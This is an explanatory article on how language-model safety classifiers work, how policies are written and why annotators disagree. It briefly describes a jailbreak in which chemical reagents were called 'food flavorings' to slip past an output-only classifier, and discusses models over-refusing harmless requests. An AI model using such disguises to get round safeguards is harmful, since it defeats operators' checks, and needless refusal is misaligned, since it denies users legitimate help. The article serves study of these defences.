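# Safety classification of text with language models: criteria, evaluation and internal representations

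## What it means to classify text as safe or unsafe

Safety classification is the task of labelling text as safe or unsafe. The text is usually a user's request to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or the model's reply. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check what goes into their models and what comes out. Researchers use them to count how often a model under test produces harmful text.

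*ThinkGuard* (2025), a paper on classifiers that explain their decisions, defines the task formally. Given an input text x and a set of guidelines G, which divides unsafe content into risk categories C₁ to Cₙ, the classifier must decide whether x complies with G, name any categories it violates, and ideally explain its decision. A written set of guidelines like G is a policy, and each kind of unsafe content it names, such as self-harm or fraud, is a harm category. The criterion is whatever actually determines whether a text counts as unsafe, and it may differ from any written policy.

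Many classifiers also output a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. Some give a separate score for each harm category. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) then takes the highest as the overall score, so a text counts as unsafe if its score in any one category is above the threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The operator can then run the classifier in a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

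Three short requests show how much the difficulty varies:

- "How do I kill a Python process?"
- "Write a letter threatening my neighbour so that he stops parking outside my house."
- "I'm a nurse. What is the maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult?"

The first is a programmer's question about stopping a running program, and only the verb makes it look violent. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same question to illustrate exaggerated safety, where a model refuses something harmless because it resembles something harmful. Most policies would classify the letter as unsafe, but under different categories. Qwen3Guard's policy lists threats under "unethical acts". The original Llama Guard's six categories do not include threats or harassment, so an annotator (the person or model assigning the label) would have to choose between violence and criminal planning. The nurse's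 question is harder, and written rules do not settle cases like it. The answer is in the leaflet that comes with the tablets, but someone planning an overdose would want the same number, and nothing in the text shows whether the writer is a nurse.

### Prompts, replies and exchanges

A safety label applies to a particular piece of text, and a single conversation contains several pieces that can be labeled separately. Inan and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to treat classifying the user's prompt and classifying the model's reply as separate tasks. They separated them because users mostly ask for information and help while models mostly provide them, so the two sides carry different risks. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the model's reply that the user should steal one from the zoo is unsafe.

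An unsafe request with a safe reply is the more familiar combination. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a paper on medical AI models, includes an exchange in which a user asks how to make a bomb and the model declines. Qwen3Guard labels the reply safe. The request for the letter to the neighbour is likewise unsafe, and a polite refusal is safe, but a finished letter is unsafe.

Inan and colleagues had specialists label both the prompt and the reply in 13,997 pairs. The specialists marked 7,228 prompts as safe but only 6,550 replies, so at least 678 safe prompts were paired with unsafe replies. A dataset with one label per conversation could not record these mismatches.

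Rao and colleagues argue for a third label, which records whether the reply is a refusal. The Python question shows why harm labels cannot capture this. Explaining how to stop the process is harmless, and so is declining to discuss violence, but only the explanation helps the programmer. WildGuard, the classifier from Rao and colleagues, therefore predicts three labels for each exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

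A prompt and a response can each look safe alone but be unsafe when read together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in which attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". To a classifier that read only the output, the text looked like a harmless discussion of flavourings. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the output in the context of the input, and successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half. Classification then took 50% more compute, which Anthropic had to offset by other means.

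A classifier can also label a reasoning trace or an unfinished reply. Reasoning models write a long trace of their working before they answer, and it can contain material that the final answer leaves out. The Qwen team collected such traces for training and had people label a separate test set of them, called "Think". An unfinished reply can need a label because chatbots show their text as they produce it. Stream, one version of Qwen3Guard, classifies the reply again after every token (roughly, every word).

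In a current product, the prompt may include files, web search results and stored memories, so a classifier can flag a conversation because of something the user never typed.

### What the labels are for

Filtering is the most direct use of safety classification. A classifier checks the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and the system blocks whatever the classifier flags. Rao and colleagues put WildGuard between users and a model and report that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

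The same model can be released with different safety filters for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the company's most capable public model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mythos also has safeguards, but they are more permissive, which is the only difference between the two according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's safety documentation.

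Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* is more specific about the "safeguards", stating that Fable 5.2 runs "automated safety checks, or classifiers, on every user request". When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it described these classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Classifiers therefore seem to account for most, and perhaps all, of the difference between the two products.

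Some flagged requests go to another model instead of being refused. Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and questions about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract Fable 5.2's reasoning get no answer from any model.

In this setting, "unsafe" can include text that the developer believes is harmless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many it thought almost certainly harmless, because it could not yet draw the line more precisely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology-related hand-overs fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The update was meant to unblock everyday health questions and clinical work, among other things,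 so the label on a question like the nurse's may well have changed that August even though its wording had not.

Researchers also use classifiers to grade other models' replies to a few hundred or a few thousand risky prompts. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses the largest generative Qwen3Guard, and a script extracts the label, harm category and refusal verdict from its output by pattern matching. *The Forgotten Shield* uses the same classifier to judge replies. Qwen3Guard's mistakes therefore affect the published safety scores of unrelated models.

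The third use is in preparing and training models. To build WildGuard's training set, Rao and colleagues instructed various language models to refuse or to comply with each prompt. The models did not always follow these instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4 label the results and moved misplaced items to the correct group. Human annotators checked 500 of these items and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the prompt labels and 95% of the refusal labels, but only 82% of the labels for harm in replies. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback while training another model. They report that the model became substantially safer and stayed about as helpful. When a classifier is used this way, the other model can learn from a flaw in its criterion and keep the effects after the classifier is no longer in use.

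### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Safety classifiers differ mainly in which part of a language model's computation they use, so it helps to know roughly how that computation works.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "How do I kill a Python process?" is around eight tokens long. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of D numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of L layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, the model from which Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it computes about a million hidden-state numbers for the Python question.

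Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, write the output of layer l for a text of T tokens as an array xₗ with T rows and D columns. A classifier usually needs one vector for the whole text, and they get it by averaging the rows:

xₗ* = (1/T) · (xₗ,₁ + xₗ,₂ + … + xₗ,T)

Another common choice is to keep only the row for the last token, because that token's hidden state is the only one that can reflect the entire text. In chatbot models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the state at "kill" is the same whether the next words are "a Python process" or "my neighbour". Only the states of later tokens can reflect the difference. Since later words never alter earlier states, a reply can also be classified while the model is still generating it.

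After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### Four kinds of classifier

The oldest design still in use is an encoder model with a classification head. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa are language models that represent text but don't generate it. They process text in both directions, so the hidden state at "kill" can reflect a later word such as "process". Developers add a head, a small final layer that turns the encoder's output into a score for each label, and train the encoder and head together on labelled examples. According to Jiao and colleagues, this approach was used mostly before large language models, mainly to detect toxic comments and hate speech. HateBERT, for example, is BERT trained further on abusive posts from Reddit.

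A probe, which is smaller still, is a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of a language model that stays fixed. It can use any layer, including the middle ones, and needs little training. For example, SIREN, built by Jiao and colleagues, adds 14 million trainable parameters to a model that has 4 billion. If the probe reads the chatbot it guards, the hidden states have already been computed, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Anthropic's newer system uses such a probe to screen all traffic and sends only the flagged exchanges to a second check, which takes more computation and combines probes with a separate classifier. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computation. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first probe because a flag leads to the second check, not to a refusal.

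Generative guard models write their verdict as text. The input to Llama Guard has four parts: the policy, an instruction to judge either the user or the model, the conversation, and the output format. The first token of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The score is the probability the model gives that first token, so a generative guard can have an adjustable threshold like any other classifier. Later guards use the same design with far more data. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on about three-quarters of their 13,997 pairs, Rao and colleagues used 86,759 items, and the Qwen team used more than 1.19 million, covering many languages. The Stream version of Qwen3Guard falls between generative guards and encoder classifiers, because it puts classification heads on a chatbot-style model and writes no text.

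A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy as an input and applies it to the text. Llama Guard does this in part, since its prompt includes the policy, but Inan and colleagues trained it on a single set of categories. To encourage it to use the policy, they deleted the violated categories from the prompt in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that judge content against any policy the developer supplies, such as a gaming forum's rules on cheating or a shopping site's rules on fake reviews. The models reason through the policy step by step before giving a verdict. Developers can change the criterion by editing the policy, whereas they would have to retrain a classifier that learned only from labelled examples, because it never sees the policy and has to infer it from what the examples have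 in common.

The reasoning makes these models slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its own internal version should examine. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from the policy. The model may not be good enough at applying the policy, or the examples may contain something about the criterion that nobody managed to write into it.

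## Why written rules do not settle what counts as unsafe

A developer has to write a policy before a classifier can apply it. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenage users, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. In the announcement, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and it presents these policies as a starting point. Some of this difficulty comes from a lack of time or expertise, but much of it would remain however well the policy was written.

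### Topics, intentions and exceptions

Most policies start from a list of harm categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses twelve in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, sexual content and specialised advice. The benchmark's paper, *AILuminate* (2025), explains that the list has to be simple for companies, academics and civil society to all adopt it.

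A list like this names topics, but harmful and legitimate requests share topics. A toxicologist and a poisoner both ask about poisons. MLCommons therefore defines its physical hazards by what a reply does. A reply violates the standard if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the harm. This is better, but the verbs still need interpreting. A reply that gives the maximum dose of paracetamol arguably enables an overdose, since it shows where the danger starts, but by that reading the leaflet in the packet does too.

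Under MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, medical, legal or financial advice is unacceptable without a disclaimer, which anyone can check from the text alone. But a disclaimer makes no difference to someone planning an overdose, and a nurse does not need one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the more recent version 1.4 of the assessment standard, which has evaluators score each reply for "legitimization" and "enablement", with thresholds that depend on the hazard. All evaluators use the same categories, but whether a reply counts as unsafe depends mostly on those scores and thresholds.

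A rule that blocks only people who intend harm would not solve the problem, because a classifier cannot verify intent from text. In the nurse's question, the only evidence of intent is the sentence "I'm a nurse", which anyone can type. A rule that accepts the claim lets through anyone who makes it, while one that ignores the claim treats nurses like everyone else. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a pair of guard models, lists claimed authorisation among the common disguises for a harmful request. Such claims are added to both harmful and harmless training examples so that the classifier learns nothing from them. This is a sensible defence against false claims, but it also means that a real nurse's claim no longer helps.

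A developer could also forbid certain kinds of content and then list exceptions for fields such as journalism, medicine and fiction. Whoever applies an exception must be able to tell a real case from a pretext, or a central case from a doubtful one. Even rules on mild subjects require this kind of judgment. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes a sample policy on spam, which it defines partly as "low-value promotional content". The policy allows "This tool changes lives" as a vague statement of benefit and forbids a guarantee of 10,000 new followers overnight as a misleading claim. It does not settle whether "This tool will triple your followers" is allowed. Most readers could decide, but they would have to rely on what they know about advertising.

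The same guide tells policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. The advice about reviewers is useful only if some ambiguity remains after drafting. Many policies also end with a catch-all for cases their writers did not foresee. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the category of unethical acts ends with behaviour that is legal but "still considered unethical", and the policy does not specify by whom. HaloGuard's much longer policy also has a general harmful category.

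### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this problem the open texture of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Looking harder at the word "vehicle" will not settle the question, so whoever applies the rule has to make a choice.

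Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove this uncertainty. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their aims are incomplete. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but before the case of the toy car came up, they had not decided how much quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment. Rules for interpreting the first rule reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, because they too are written in general words.

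Safety policies have the same mix of settled and unsettled cases. "How do I kill a Python process?" is clearly safe, and the threatening letter to the neighbour is clearly unsafe under most policies. But suppose the user wants the letter for a crime novel. Whoever wrote the rule against threats probably never decided how to treat a convincing fictional threat that the user could also send to a real person, so their aim doesn't settle the case, just as the park-keepers' aim didn't settle theirs.

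The nurse's question is difficult for a different reason. The policy writers may know exactly what they want, which is to answer nurses and protect people in danger, but the text does not establish who the user is. A court could hear evidence about that. A classifier needs the information from outside the text, for example from a vetting process like the one for Anthropic's Mythos.

Two objections from Hart's critics also apply to classifiers. Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of the park example, argued that even the clear cases depend on purpose. A working military truck is certainly a vehicle, but the ban hardly seems meant to stop veterans from mounting one on a pedestal as a war memorial. Similarly, a page of racial slurs that looks like a clear case of hate speech may be training material for moderators. Ronald Dworkin objected to the idea that judges are free to choose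 when no rule settles a case, arguing that principles still bind them. But unlike rules, principles have weight, so a judge must balance them against one another, and this balancing is also hard to write down.

### Giving the same rules to different readers

If rules have open texture, competent readers should disagree about what a rule requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models as the readers. Five models other than Claude judged whether real chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic had published for the model's behaviour. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The rules with the most disagreement included one that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's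 benefit", on which the models disagreed more than 85% of the time.

These rules are vaguer than a typical safety policy, so a rule against bomb-making instructions would probably cause less disagreement. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in the models' ability. The study is useful because the researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement with two methods borrowed from law.

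They measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of readers who return a given verdict, the entropy for one conversation is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts, it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.72.

The first method He and colleagues tried was to tell every model how to interpret the rules. They adapted twelve strategies from the canons that judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. Different strategies helped with different rules, and only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit, which is roughly what Hart would have predicted.

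The second method was to rewrite the rules. Here one model acted as all twelve readers by following each of the twelve strategies in turn. If one reading differed from the other eleven, the entropy would be 0.41. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and its average entropy was 0.265. The rewritten version required that replies "must not promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell to 0.027. Four other rules improved by similar amounts.

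The new rule demands less than the old one, and a rule that nearly every text satisfies will produce near-perfect agreement. A soup recipe does not promote torture, but readers could well disagree about whether it discourages and opposes torture. Since the test conversations were ordinary ones, much of the improvement in agreement may come from replies that had nothing to do with torture. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewrites saw no substantial change of meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning and that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule-maker wanted.

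Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that annotators have a latitude similar to judicial discretion, which judges exercise when the law does not dictate an answer, and that hardly anyone supervises how annotators use it. Judges give reasons, follow precedent and face appeals, while an annotator usually records a label without a reason. A model trained on such labels can repeat the annotator's choice in millions of conversations.

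Buyl and colleagues used two datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which reply each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. Where the principles agreed, human annotators still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset, and between 14% and 20% of the time in the other, depending on the question they had to answer.

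Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary, which seems too strong. The 21 principles came from a separate project, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions, so the annotators were not breaking rules they had been given. The "consensus" was also GPT-4o's own reading of the principles, which is why GPT-4o went against it less than 1% of the time when acting as an annotator.

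Their structural argument does not depend on these numbers, and it matters more to someone drafting a policy. More specific principles can reduce conflicts, but they leave more cases that no principle covers. Adding principles fills those gaps but creates new conflicts. Writing more can change where annotators need discretion, but it is unlikely to remove the need.

### Passing the policy in at run time

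If no policy is ever final, one response is to make policies easy to change. The gpt-oss-safeguard models do this by taking the developer's policy as input along with the text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models received several policies at once. A text counted as correctly classified only if the model's output matched the reference label under every policy.

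| Model | Texts with every verdict correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safeguard training) | 32.5% |

These scores are low partly because exact match counts a text as correct only when the classifier is right on every policy. If a classifier is right on each policy with probability a, and its errors are independent, it is right on all k policies with probability aᵏ. With eight policies and 90% accuracy on each, the score would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. OpenAI does not state how many policies the test used, so by the same formula a score of 46.3% could mean 77% accuracy per policy with three policies or 96% with twenty. The errors are probably not independent, because a text that is hard to judge under one policy tends to be hard under related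 ones. The table therefore supports a ranking of the models but not an estimate of how often any of them misapplies a given policy.

The ranking is fairly encouraging for the approach, since training on the task added almost 14 points to the larger open model, and both safeguard models scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI describes as much bigger. The results were closer on two public test sets. OpenAI reports these as F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags) with precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe). Both safeguard models reached 82.9 on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, against 79.8 for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, they scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking. For the 2022 dataset, OpenAI had to adapt one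 of its current policies, because the policy had changed since the annotators labelled the texts. Reference labels reflect a particular version of a policy, so a model that correctly applies a newer version will lose points where the two versions differ.

The policy should also be short. OpenAI's guide reports that the model can give reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but that 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, worked better in early testing. Each extra policy in the prompt reduces accuracy slightly but noticeably. A one-page policy cannot cover the crime novel, the moderators' training material and many other exceptions.

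OpenAI concedes that dedicated classifiers can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and its guide states more strongly that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will "likely" outperform the model on a given task. The model's written reasoning also doesn't prove that it applied the policy, since OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. All these results date from October 2025, and newer models may well read policies more accurately.

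### Writing down both sides of the boundary

By contrast, Astroware AI, the company behind HaloGuard, wrote a very long policy. It calls the policy a constitution, following Anthropic's work on classifiers, and uses it to generate the training data. The classifier doesn't have to read the policy at run time, so the policy's length is not a problem. The constitution has 46 files, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine files cover harmful subjects, and each also describes the legitimate uses that border on the harm. The other 17 cover ordinary subjects such as cooking and programming.

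The file on violence, for example, has a subcategory on choosing and applying accelerants for arson. The entry lists phrases that such requests share with innocent ones, including "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It then lists the innocent uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, such as analysing a fire investigator's report. Another part of the file covers figures of speech, like the one in a company's hope to "kill it in the market".

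From entries like these, a language model writes a harmful request and a harmless twin in the same call, which researchers call a counterfactual pair. The twins share a topic, a tone and as much vocabulary as possible, but differ in purpose. For the arson entry, the harmful request might be about how to make a fire spread faster with an accelerant, and the harmless one about how investigators can tell that someone used one. Each harmless twin takes one of nine angles, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic, and its specification lists four to six real statutes, cases, datasets or similar anchors. The software does not build the dataset if any harmful subcategory lacks a twin. Of the roughly 1.26 million requests in the final dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and the rest are ordinary.

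The Qwen team also trained on pairs, but theirs were less closely matched, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". A classifier can learn from this pair that the word "make" is harmless, and still get both prompts right by flagging every mention of a bomb. HaloGuard's pairs prevent this because the dangerous vocabulary appears in both prompts.

The method depends on the purpose being visible in the text, which it isn't in the nurse's question. The harmful and harmless versions are identical, so no one can build the pair. The nine angles may also cause trouble, since they all make the harmless request sound like the work of a scholar or a professional, and people with innocent reasons often ask without giving one. HaloGuard's developers guard against some of this by matching style across each pair and by adding educational pretexts to harmful requests too, but a blunt question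 with no stated reason remains difficult to classify.

A detailed constitution also does not guarantee that the classifier learns it. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, although the constitution is the same for every language. The developers attribute this to limited training data for those languages. The larger model was only somewhat better.

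Finally, a longer policy still represents only one view of what is unsafe. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with the labels in English test sets, and judged each against their constitution. They decided that the label was wrong in 731 cases and the model in 648, and left 41 unresolved as ambiguous. They changed the label on a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you" from harmful to safe. They did the same for a question about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos, because viewing public photos is legal. Many platforms would disagree with the second decision, and a few would disagree with the first.

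Many of the changed labels, which the developers call benchmark errors, seem to reflect differences between two criteria instead. The developers also reviewed only the labels that disagreed with HaloGuard, so any label that was wrong in the same way as the model stayed in place. The corrections could therefore only raise the model's score, and the smaller model's F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3.

### Adding a third label

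Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for texts that have no single right classification, and it leaves the decision on them to the operator. Very few of the Qwen team's training examples, whether labelled by people or generated by models, fell into this class, so the team produced the label mechanically.

The team had noticed that a classifier trained on twice as many safe examples becomes more permissive and changes its verdict on borderline texts. They split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Both models then labelled the second half, and any text on which they disagreed was labelled controversial. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, so that no model labelled texts it had trained on. A further round, with the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher, corrected remaining errors.

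The written policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context, but in the training data it is content whose label changes when the mix of examples changes. The two categories probably overlap a good deal, but not completely. A text can fall near a model's boundary because it is obscure or badly written. And if both models are confident that a question about drug doses is safe, it will not be labeled controversial, even if its harmfulness depends heavily on who is asking.

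Even so, the label turns out to be informative about the test sets. The Qwen team scored the model on each one in strict mode, where controversial texts count as unsafe, and again in loose mode. These are the F1 scores of the largest version on prompts:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
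| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Switching from the strict to the loose setting gains 14 points on ToxicChat and loses 15 on Aegis. The model and the texts are the same in both columns, so the change must come from how each dataset's annotators treated borderline content. Aegis's annotators evidently counted much more of it as unsafe. A classifier with only two labels would have to match one group's standard, and would score poorly on the other group's test set.

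The Qwen team reports a headline average of 90.0, choosing the better mode for each test set. Using either mode throughout gives about 86. An operator has no reference labels for live traffic to guide that choice, so 86 is a fairer estimate of how a fixed setting would perform across such a mixture. An operator whose criterion clearly resembles that of one test set can reasonably expect a result closer to the score on that set.

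Adding a middle class replaces the one disputed boundary between safe and unsafe with two, and texts near either boundary are as hard to classify as before. Each mode also treats all controversial content alike, but a hospital might want to allow borderline questions about drugs while blocking borderline sexual content. Since Qwen3Guard also outputs a harm category, the hospital could combine the category with the safety label and set a different rule for each category, but its staff would have to write those rules.

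## Who assigns the labels, and why they disagree

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its output with reference labels, which someone assigns by applying a policy to each text. Each text usually gets one label, safe or unsafe, and researchers count every mismatch as the classifier's mistake. This is fair only if the labels are reliable, but annotators often disagree with one another, and researchers who relabel an existing dataset tend to change a substantial share of the labels.

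### Experts, crowds and models

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from a team mostly at Google, allows an unusually direct comparison between the judgments of experts and ordinary people. The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, and each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe.

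In-house trust and safety experts also labelled the same conversations. One expert assigned each label, and a pool of five verified it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the reply unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. The experts probably applied the company's policy more accurately, since they write the guidelines for raters, but their labels are not necessarily a better guide to what users would consider unsafe.

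A majority vote among a few raters also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 40% of the people a company might hire would call a certain reply unsafe. If the company picks three of these potential hires at random, the majority will call the reply unsafe 35% of the time, even though most potential hires would not. The figure is 32% with five raters and under 2% with a hundred.

Language models now do much of the labelling because they are cheap. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GuardZoo from 32,460 samples in nine earlier datasets. Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled every sample. They agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories in 20,133 cases, and the researchers kept those labels. Human adjudicators decided the other 12,327, or 38%, though Mo and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated.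 No person reviewed the unanimous labels, so any mistake that all three models shared remains in the benchmark.

Models can also revise labels that people or software assigned earlier. In *Protect*, a paper from the guardrail vendor FutureAGI, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) found that many labels in the datasets they had collected came from keyword matching. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro reconsider 48,218 texts, and it changed 20.9% of the labels, moving 9,738 texts from unsafe to safe and 341 from safe to unsafe. The researchers audited only samples of these changes.

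People who check a model's labels confirm most of them. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, showed annotators each text with its harm category and the relevant rule, and asked whether the text broke the rule. Individual annotators agreed with the model-generated label 88.1% of the time for the original requests and 82.8% for versions that a model had refined or turned into attacks. Agreement fell to 72.6% for replies, even though annotators could see the rule.

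### Measuring agreement

Percentages like these can flatter annotators. If two people label nearly everything safe, they will agree on most texts even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two annotators each mark 30% of texts as unsafe and give the same label to 85% of all texts. If they labelled independently, both would choose "unsafe" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of texts and "safe" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, which means their agreement is about 64% of the way from chance to perfect.

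Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. The annotators for *SalamahBench*, the Arabic safety test, agreed on whether a reply was safe in 85.83% of 1,440 cases, with a kappa of 0.714. They agreed more often on whether a reply was a refusal (90.83%), but kappa was lower (0.669). These figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% for safety and 72% for refusals. Chance agreement would reach 72% if one of the two refusal labels applied to only about a sixth of the replies.

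For this reason, *SalamahBench* also reports a variant called PABAK, which sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the mix of labels, so it equals 2pₒ − 1 for two labels. PABAK is 0.717 for safety. The same formula gives 0.82 for refusals, which reverses the order of the two tasks. Allowing a third safety class lowered raw agreement on the same replies to 78.12%.

The choice of measure can change which group of raters appears to agree most. In DICES, agreement is highest among Latine raters when measured by a reliability coefficient, but highest among white raters when measured by the average share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

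The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a commonly used scale in 1977, on which a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate agreement and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is substantial. They acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because annotators can share a misunderstanding.

### Misread tasks, ambiguous policies and different values

No coefficient explains why annotators disagree, and the explanation determines what a developer should do. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes:

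- **Operational failure.** The annotator misreads the task or carries it out badly. For example, someone whose job is to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange. Clearer instructions and quality control can help.
- **Policy ambiguity.** The wording leaves room for interpretation. A ban on offensive language may not settle whether a teacher can quote it. The developer should clarify the policy.
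- **Value pluralism.** Annotators understand the task and the policy but have different views of what is harmful. Better drafting won't resolve this, so the developer has to decide how to take the different views into account.

A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement alike. It may remove careless mistakes, but it also removes considered minority views and hides gaps in the policy. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous rules and differing values overlap as causes, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

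The simplest way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them for their reasons, but this is expensive, and people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable, as is the written reasoning of language models. Annotator policy models are an attempt to infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone.

### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

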